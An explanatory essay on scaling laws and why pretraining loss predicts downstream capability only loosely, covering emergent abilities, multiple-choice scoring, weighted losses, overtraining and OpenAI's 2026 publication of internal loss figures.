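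The relationship between loss and task score also depends on the text used to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on a collection of programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which training text looked better. A developer therefore has to recheck a curve from loss to score after changing the training text, the text used to measure loss, or the test format.

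### From log-probability to accuracy

Performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast, even though the model only has to prefer one listed option to a few others. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained why. Using five families of openly available models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how closely the score on each question followed compute within each family. One of their measures was a rank correlation, which is 1 if every increase in compute raises the score on that question.

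Accuracy is calculated in a series of steps, and the researchers measured the correlation at each step. The figures here are for ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions.

1. The model gives a log-probability to the right option, out of everything it could have written. On about 90% of the questions, the correlation between this number and compute was above 0.75.
2. Exponentiating turns the log-probability into a probability. The order of the models stays the same, and so does the rank correlation.
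3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the right option's share among them. Now only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75.
4. The model scores 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. This weakened the correlation further.

The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. Predictions start to get worse at the third stage because the wrong options enter the calculation there. When the right option among four has a probability of 0.4, the model answers correctly if the wrong ones share the remaining 0.6 equally, but incorrectly if one of them has all of it. Even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability can't distinguish these two cases.

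A worked example with invented probabilities for three models of increasing size shows how this can affect a trend. Each model's probabilities add up to far less than 1 because the model could also have written many things besides the options.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Probability of a tempting wrong option | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
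| Probability of the other two options together | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the right option | 3.91 | 3.22 | 2.53 |
| Right option's share of the four | 29% | 27% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With each larger model, the probability of the right option doubles, so the loss on it falls by 0.69. Between the small and the medium model, the right option's share of the total probability on the four options drops slightly and accuracy stays at zero, because the probability of the tempting option grows even more. The large model lowers the loss by the same amount again and gets the question right. Someone who had seen only the accuracy of the two smaller models would have concluded that compute doesn't help here.

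Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together on several benchmarks, presumably because a model that has learned what kind of answer a question calls for will favour all options of that kind. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest that researchers might fit a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends.

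They also argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a large test. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so gains and losses may not balance. This is in slight tension with the accurate averages that Gadre's team obtained. Both can be true if the wrong options affect accuracy in a systematic way that changes smoothly with scale, because constants fitted to measured scores would account for that effect. The fit would then hold only while the effect kept changing in the same way.

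### Sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drew attention to the most extreme failures of extrapolation. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Plotted against scale, scores stay near chance and then climb steeply. Wei and colleagues concluded that further scaling might bring more such abilities, which by their definition nobody could list in advance.

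Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for long tasks. If an answer has n tokens, each right with an independent probability p, and the scoring rule gives credit only when all of them are right, then

accuracy ≈ pⁿ

Real errors aren't independent, as they acknowledge, but the approximation produces curves much like the published ones. For an answer of ten tokens it gives:

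| Accuracy per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Exact match on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The middle column falls steadily. The right-hand column stays near zero while the model goes from useless to getting half of the tokens right, and rises mostly after that. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% will nearly always score zero, so it seems to lack the ability completely.

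The three researchers tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability appeared abruptly on the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match.

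"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which others had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two scoring rules, exact match or picking the right option from a list. When the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

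According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists don't think this work fully dispels the notion of emergence. One objection is that the harsh rule is often the one that matters to users. A ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is as useless as one with five. For someone who needs exact answers, going from 11% to 60% of them right changes what the model can be used for, even if the average number of wrong tokens only fell from 2 to 0.5.

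Both sides can be right, because an improvement can be sudden and still predictable. If researchers can extrapolate the accuracy per token, they can calculate in advance when exact match will take off. But the calculation magnifies errors. A forecast that per-token accuracy will be between 0.93 and 0.97 puts exact match on ten tokens anywhere between 48% and 74%. A smooth curve that researchers find after the jump also doesn't help much unless they could have chosen the same measure beforehand. The later study of multiple-choice tests, which shares several authors with the *Mirage* paper, qualifies the earlier result by showing that smoothing a curve doesn't necessarily make it predictable. The Brier score followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but no more closely than the right option's share, so it didn't restore the predictability lost when the wrong options entered the calculation.

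Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks began to improve only after the loss fell to a certain level, even under a gentler scoring rule. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on twelve datasets. On eight of these, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, the models stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually.

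The threshold was at about the same loss for models of all three sizes, so a small model trained for long enough crossed it too. At equal loss, model size made no visible difference to scores. For the easier datasets, the rank correlation between loss and score was mostly around −0.98, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with a higher score. On MMLU it was −0.80. Du and colleagues therefore propose to define an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

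This seems to contradict the finding that only 39% of tests are predictable, but the two concern different things. Du and colleagues show that loss determines the score when the training text, tokenizer and architecture stay the same. They don't show that anyone could have known the shape of the curve beforehand, and for the four hard datasets the evidence points the other way. They also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of these stayed close to chance on the same four. Nothing in their scores would have given away that a threshold lay ahead at 2.2. (The number itself applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer.)

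To check whether the scoring rule had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice. Performance still stayed flat before the threshold and rose after it. Performance measured by the Brier score also rose at the threshold. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, but they note that a better score does not necessarily mean the model is better at the task.

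That is good evidence against the simplest version of the mirage explanation, but it is less conclusive than it looks. Du and colleagues compare the probability of the correct choice with a random-guessing level, so this probability is presumably the correct answer's share among the four options. That share also depends on how the model treats the wrong answers, so the plain log-probability of the right answer may have been improving all along. They suspect the threshold comes from the difficulty of the task. RACE, a reading test, has nearly the same format as MMLU but supplies an article containing the answers, and scores on it rose from the start.

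The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous scoring smooths some jumps and leaves others. One kind of remaining jump appears when researchers train the same model several times with different random starting values. The results can fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without. Average performance across many runs may then rise gradually with scale even though performance in each run still jumps. A developer who can afford only one large run will get one of these results rather than the average.

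### Attempts to do better in 2026

Even if no formula fits all tests, it may be possible to forecast accuracy without one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how a language model's accuracy will change over the rest of its training. They used data from 144 public pretraining runs, each with scores on 66 tests. NeuNeu bases its forecast on the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the unfinished model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Hu and colleagues included these probabilities because two models can have the same average loss but very different distributions of easy and hard tokens.

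NeuNeu's accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points on runs outside its training data. The standard S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy was off by 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss. The table compares both with a simple baseline that always predicts the average accuracy of the training runs.

| Test | Always predicting the average | S-shaped curve | NeuNeu |
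|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, knowing the exact future loss improved the S-shaped curve's predictions by only about half a point. NeuNeu's predictions were also weak on BoolQ. It did generalize beyond its training data, including to models of up to 12 billion parameters (its training runs stopped at 1 billion), one model that wasn't a pure transformer, and tests left out of its training. Its uncertainty estimates were about right, with 77.6% of the results falling inside a range that should contain 80%.

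Hu and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two training runs after seeing the first fifth of each. With NeuNeu, they picked the run with the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% with the S-shaped curve and 50% by chance. That gain is useful for somebody deciding which run to continue, but the choice is still wrong almost one time in four.

A version of NeuNeu given only the earlier accuracies, with no loss information, achieved roughly 90% of the reduction in error. The individual token probabilities supplied the other 10%, and adding the average loss to the accuracies didn't help. The best guide to a model's later score on a test was therefore its earlier score on the same test. Because the method relies on earlier scores, it needs a run that is already a fifth complete, so developers have to spend a large part of the money before they can use it to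 predict what a model will be able to do. Hu and colleagues have tried it only on classification tests, where the model selects an answer, and not on tasks where it has to write one.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how small a model can be and still show a scaling law for loss. They did not try to forecast test scores. Earlier researchers had found such laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found them in models of 4 to 34 million parameters, provided that they tuned the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training). They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

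Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. The search is still practical because the smaller model trains in under an hour on a single GPU.

Extrapolating far beyond the small models still failed. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each size, and the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. This affected a comparison between two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. Putting them before each block gave better results at the sizes tested. When the researchers let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves eventually crossed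 and predicted that the other design would do better, but the curves didn't cross when they assumed a common irreducible loss.

Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal loss, much as Du and colleagues observed. They checked this on a few easy tests, and both architectures fell on the same curve. Under this assumption, a researcher can choose between two architectures without knowing what ability a given loss will bring, because the one that reaches that loss with less compute also reaches the ability with less compute. But the assumption doesn't let anyone predict whether a model with a hundred times the compute will be able to do a particular job. It also fails when developers change the training data, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that small experiments are then of limited use for predicting how large models will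 turn out.

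## Why can models with the same loss differ in ability?

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so two models can have the same loss but predict different tokens well. For example, in a 1,000-token passage that works through a problem, whether the answer is right might depend on just five tokens, the intermediate results. The table compares two improvements to a model that initially gives each of those five tokens a probability of 0.1.

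| | Fall in average loss | Probability of each decisive token | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 0.10 | 0.001% |
| Loss falls by 0.01 on each of the other 995 tokens | 0.00995 | 0.10 | 0.001% |
| Loss falls by 1.99 on each of the five decisive tokens | 0.00995 | 0.73 | 21% |

Both improvements reduce the total loss by 9.95, but one makes each ordinary token 1% more probable, a change no reader would notice, while the other makes each decisive token about seven times as probable. The average loss can even fall while the model gets worse at the problem. If the loss falls by 0.01 on each ordinary token and rises by 1 on each decisive token, the average still falls by about 0.005. The last column of the table assumes that the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities and that errors are independent.

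The arithmetic allows any of these outcomes, so only experiments can show how training actually divides its gains.

### How closely loss tracks ability

Across models from different developers, loss tracks ability closely if researchers measure it on suitable text. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the losses of 31 public models with their scores on 12 benchmarks to test the old idea that good compression amounts to intelligence. They defined intelligence as a model's average benchmark score. Any language model can be used to compress text, because arithmetic coding can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. A model with a lower loss therefore compresses a text into fewer bits.

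They measured bits per character on web pages, code (mostly Python) and mathematical papers. All the text was recent, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean scores rose in an exact straight line as loss fell.

| Benchmarks | Text used to measure loss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | All three kinds | −0.93 |
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 |
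| Coding | Code | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematical papers | −0.953 |
| Knowledge and common sense | Code | −0.826 |
| Mathematics | Web pages | −0.623 |

The last row matters most for scaling laws, because developers usually fit them to loss on general text. In a straight-line fit, loss on mathematical papers accounts for 91% of the variation in mathematics scores (the square of the correlation), while loss on web pages accounts for only 39%. When a task needs two skills, loss on a mixture of texts predicts scores best. On word problems that the models solved by writing short programs, scores had a correlation of −0.73 with loss on code, −0.79 with loss on mathematical papers, and −0.93 with loss on both together.

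These are strong results, but the general-purpose models ranged from 6 to 72 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Even with all three kinds of text, the fitted line was typically off by about 3 points when predicting a model's average score, enough to put two similar models in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they found signs that these models had trained on the benchmarks' questions. The Qwen models scored higher than expected from their loss. The Deepseek-coder models also did so on two coding tests, perhaps for a similar reason, but the researchers couldn't verify that.

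Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines the relationship between loss on general text and loss on a test's correct answers. With more than 6,000 checkpoints, they found that it usually follows a shifted power law:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses a model trained on a given dataset could reach on the test and on the text, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve. Changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different type of network, made little difference. Changing the training dataset moved the models to a different curve.

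Their results for three transformers, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, show how large the effect is. All figures are losses, so lower is better. The first column of figures is the average over five collections of general text.

| Training text | General text | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
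| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, copyrighted parts removed) | 3.41 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same loss on general text, but the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on the correct answers to MMLU's exam questions is more than 3 lower. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test understanding of everyday situations. The Pile model has the lowest loss on general text but the highest on those two tests.

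These models are tiny. A lower loss on the correct answers doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the probability the model gives the wrong options. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers followed the formula throughout.

Differences in method may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Huang's models fell close to one line despite having different training data, but they differed greatly in overall quality, and Huang and colleagues chose text that resembled each group of tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models of equal size and training length, which made the effect of different data easier to see. Large developers may also train on fairly similar mixtures of text, in which case their models would lie on neighbouring curves.

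### Skills that are rare in the text

The effect of training data suggests why loss and wanted skills might become less closely linked as models grow. A model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones. For a weak model, almost any improvement in predicting web text also helps with mathematics or programming, because the model has to learn the language in which people write about them. Once it has learned those basics, most of what remains to be predicted on the web is unrelated to either subject, such as celebrity news, the house styles of forums and the wording of advertisements. Proofs and research-level code are a very small part of the total. More scale should still improve the model's mathematics and programming, but by less and less for each reduction in loss.

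How much a skill affects the loss depends on how often the text requires it. Suppose again that a model's probability for the right token rises from 0.1 to 0.9 wherever predicting it requires advanced mathematics. If those tokens are one in 100,000, the average loss falls by 0.00002. If a developer selects text in which they are one in 100, the same improvement lowers the loss by 0.02. The skill is also much easier to learn from the selected text, which requires it a thousand times as often.

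Difficulty for humans has little to do with this. Advanced mathematical writing can be easier to predict than a personal blog, because its conventions and its logic constrain what comes next, while a blogger may mention a friend's name that no amount of learning could supply. Chinchilla's loss per byte, for example, was half as high on computer code as on general web pages. A model can therefore learn demanding material well if there is enough of it in the training text. (How much of recent progress came from better text is a separate matter.)

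This account fits the weak correlation between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, but the correlation doesn't establish it because Huang's models differed in data as well as scale. A direct test would be to train progressively larger models on the same web text and check whether each fall in loss brought a smaller gain in mathematics scores than the last.

Better prediction can make answers worse. If most web pages that ask a certain question answer it wrongly, the model with the lowest loss is the one most likely to give the wrong answer. This may explain some of the inverse scaling that Lourie and colleagues found. The trend may not last, because a still larger model might infer from the context that a careful answer is needed, and results on some of the tests they examined did change direction as models grew.

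### Giving some tokens more weight

If models with the same loss differ in ability because loss counts every token equally, one remedy is to give some tokens more weight than others. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, motivated by two observations. First, the team trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same sources, mixed in different proportions, and got different scores on HellaSwag and on BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) for the same compute. The paper notes that earlier work on translation had also found that the choice of pretraining text changes how scores improve with scale. Second, some public models had the same loss per character but different scores on MMLU and BBH.

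They therefore replaced the plain average with a weighted one:

C = −(1/N) × (w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ)

Here N is the number of characters in the text, and each w is the weight of one token. If every w is 1, C is the ordinary loss per character. To set the weights, the researchers froze a small language model and added one trainable layer that assigns a weight to each token. They then alternated between fitting an S-shaped curve that predicts many models' benchmark scores from C and adjusting the weights to make those predictions more accurate. The text consisted of just 550 examples, drawn mostly from the benchmarks themselves.

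They fitted the weights on smaller public models and tested them on larger models from the same series. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Test | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Loss on the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
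| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

On three of these tests, weighting cut the error by more than two-thirds. On HellaSwag the plain average did slightly better, which makes sense because HellaSwag tests ordinary text continuation. The loss on the correct answers did worst on every test, perhaps because it depends on how often each developer's training text included similar questions.

In a puzzle where seven friends repeatedly swap coloured balls, for example, the method gave high weights to tokens that a model can predict only by tracking the swaps. The individual token losses therefore contained the information needed to predict scores, but averaging had obscured it. However, the weights are calculated from other models' scores on the same benchmark, so a developer can't calculate them for a skill that nobody has tested or that no available model has.

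### Errors that the average hides or magnifies

A model can make a serious error on a long text and still have a low average loss. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a transformer can confidently copy a row of zeros of any length. If the last zero is changed to a one in a long enough row, the change affects the network's output so little that the model still writes a zero at the end. The average loss stays low because only one token is wrong. In a string of 1,000 digits, if the model gave the final one a probability of 0.001 and was practically certain of the other 999 digits, its average loss would be about 0.007.

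The proof covers most transformers in current use because it assumes only a mild condition on how they encode a token's position. It concerns very long strings, so the researchers also tested Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and a small transformer they had trained to copy. As the strings grew towards 1,000 digits, the probability of copying the final digit fell sharply while the losses on the two strings converged, though Gemma's results were noisy.

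Loss can also rank models wrongly on a single yes-or-no question, with no averaging over a long text. It rewards a model for the probability it gives to the right answer, so it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers a share a of questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Its loss is

L = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

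Four invented models show what this can do:

| Share of correct answers | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.93 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.63 |

The most accurate model doesn't have the lowest loss, and the least accurate one has a lower loss than a model that gets 80% right. A model with 99% confidence would need to answer about 86% of the questions correctly to match the loss of the one that gets 70% right. This penalty is partly useful, because someone who relies on a model's stated probabilities has good reason to mind overconfidence. But a user who only sees the chosen answer would prefer the more accurate model, and a simple rescaling could correct its confidence without changing any answer.

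To find out when such reversals happen in practice, they trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and compared each checkpoint's loss with its score. On new strings of up to 16 digits, the maximum length in training, the correlation was −0.94, about as strong as in Huang's comparison. On strings of 128 digits it was +0.31, so checkpoints with a lower loss tended to do slightly worse, and the best checkpoint had one of the highest losses. Transformers are known to struggle with this task on longer strings, so it is close to a worst case. It still shows that loss can predict scores well on data like the training data but fail to do so on other kinds of data.

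Because the logarithm has no lower limit, the loss can also magnify a harmless quirk. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The paper assesses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. They point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, so a single "zebra" in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

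In a milder version, three tokens in a thousand would contain the letter, and the model would give each of them a probability of one in a billion. Its average loss would rise by about 0.06, slightly more than the reduction that the refitted Chinchilla curve predicts from ten times Chinchilla's compute. Judged by its loss, the model would seem to have been trained with much less compute than it was, but almost nobody would notice the difference in its work.

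Larsen and colleagues expect auditors would catch the Z trick. They worry more about unclear cases, such as an unusual tokenizer, a switch to predicting several tokens at once, or training data that raises the perplexity in a way that is hard to undo. Auditors might have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. All three writers still support a limit on perplexity as one measure among several.

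### Equal predictions from different networks

Models with the same average loss can make different predictions. Even when their predictions match, they can differ in what they can learn next, because many settings of a network's parameters produce the same output. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with artificial languages. They had written the languages' rules, so they could calculate the true probability of every token and therefore the exact irreducible loss. They trained networks to fill in a hidden token from those around it until the loss had almost reached that minimum.

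They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to answer questions about sentence structure. The table shows three cases from one language, whose irreducible loss was 3.196.

| Network | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
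| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicts perfectly but performs worst, because it contains only the right probabilities and not the intermediate steps a network would use to compute them. Accuracy also kept rising when ordinary training continued after the loss had stopped falling, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

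Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness, which means how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Their example is a language in which each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the network must predict one hidden bracket. It can do this by counting, or by fitting the answers with a large set of random features. Both methods predict perfectly, but only the counting network has learned something useful for a next task of measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string of brackets is. They prove that the counting solution is the flattest one in this setting. They also show that the randomness in ordinary training slowly moves a network towards flatter solutions once its loss can fall no further.

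Real language models, by contrast, still have a loss above its floor. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect at equal loss, as had Du and colleagues. Both studies tested models directly, without training a classifier on them or fine-tuning them, so their results are compatible with the advantage found for larger networks. That advantage might appear only near the floor, or only in further training.

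### Lower loss, worse fine-tuning

Further training matters because few people use a base model as it is. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on every test. After fine-tuning on one widely used dataset, it did worse, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and by about 2% on ARC's science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

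They traced the cause in models of 15 to 90 million parameters, which they trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, the damage increased with the length of pretraining. Longer pretraining also kept lowering the loss before the noise was added, but by less and less. The growing damage eventually outweighed these gains, so the loss after the noise fell at first and then rose. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could also keep the model from learning the new task well.

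A simplified mathematical model helps to explain the turning point. In it, a network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each new feature improves its predictions but also gives noise one more thing to disturb. Learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², this is positive, and learning any more of them does net harm.

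This is consistent with Liu's finding that extra training helps, because in both studies the models whose parameters tolerated changes better also adapted better. Liu's networks had nothing left to learn about their artificial languages, so extra training could only make them flatter, whereas OLMo-1B was still learning new features.

The evidence from real models is limited. All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. The small-scale experiments removed this difference and still showed the effect. OLMo-1B deteriorated only beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, more than 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter version, but even 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a model of that size.

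## Has capability followed loss in the largest models?

Companies that train the largest models rarely publish their losses, so for several years outsiders had to rely on the products on sale and what employees told journalists to judge whether scaling still worked. That evidence looked bad for scaling in late 2024 and much better by the autumn of 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI published losses for its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, which let outsiders compare loss with capability in frontier models.

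### Reports that scaling had stopped

In autumn 2024, news outlets announced that scaling was dead. Companies were reportedly no longer seeing enough return on ever larger pretraining runs, as the AI news site Transformer recounted a year later in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A scaling law can hold even when the return is disappointing. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, so a company could get exactly the predicted improvement and still decide it wasn't worth the money.

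GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. It was the largest model OpenAI had trained, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 lacked the reasoning training that OpenAI had introduced in another model five months earlier, which made the comparison harder for it.

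The people who built GPT-4.5 saw it differently. In notes on the model, Lockwood quotes team members as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stands for about 100 times more compute. Half a step would then be about ten times more compute. They also said that OpenAI can predict a model's test loss in advance, and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". A team that judges a model by its loss can therefore count it as a success while customers, who compare products on tasks such as coding, see little reason to pay for it.

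GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute. Another such increase would have required about 10²⁷ operations, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI explains the decision mainly by cost. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If OpenAI spent about $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, as Epoch supposes, tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million and tripling post-training an extra $4 million. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. This saving applies only to the training run, and the total cost of developing the model may not have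 fallen, because experiments took more compute than before.

OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimates, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run could have occupied around half the company's GPUs for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years would require ten times more capacity each year, which You called unrealistic. He thought one every three years might be feasible, though even that requires about five times more capacity each year.

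Both explanations suggest a pause in scaling, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Neither explanation implies that the link between compute and loss failed. OpenAI didn't carry out a hundredfold larger training run, so we can't tell from GPT-5 what one would have achieved.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, drew a stronger conclusion in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. Within months, OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall quickly.

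### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published the losses on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is a good test because a model can't have memorised it from the web. OpenAI didn't pick this measure to flatter its newest models, since the GPT-4.5 team had already called the internal codebase its best held-out test. Lockwood quotes the team's joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

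The essay links several values to abilities. The table's third column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Loss | Mean probability of the right token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | First solutions to open mathematics problems |
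| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities, which he can't name |

He also says that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as losses went below 0.8.

These percentages are geometric means of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens, not the share of tokens it would guess correctly. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 90% and the next 18% has a geometric mean of 40%, the same as GPT-4's. In code, many tokens, such as closing brackets, are nearly certain, so most of the loss comes from the others.

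Ability changed a lot while the average rose only from 40% to 47%, but a small change in the average can correspond to a large change in how well a model predicts whole passages. Each token became 16% more probable on average, which makes a passage of 100 tokens about three million times more probable. That doesn't make the model three million times better at programming, since a programmer can write the same function in many ways.

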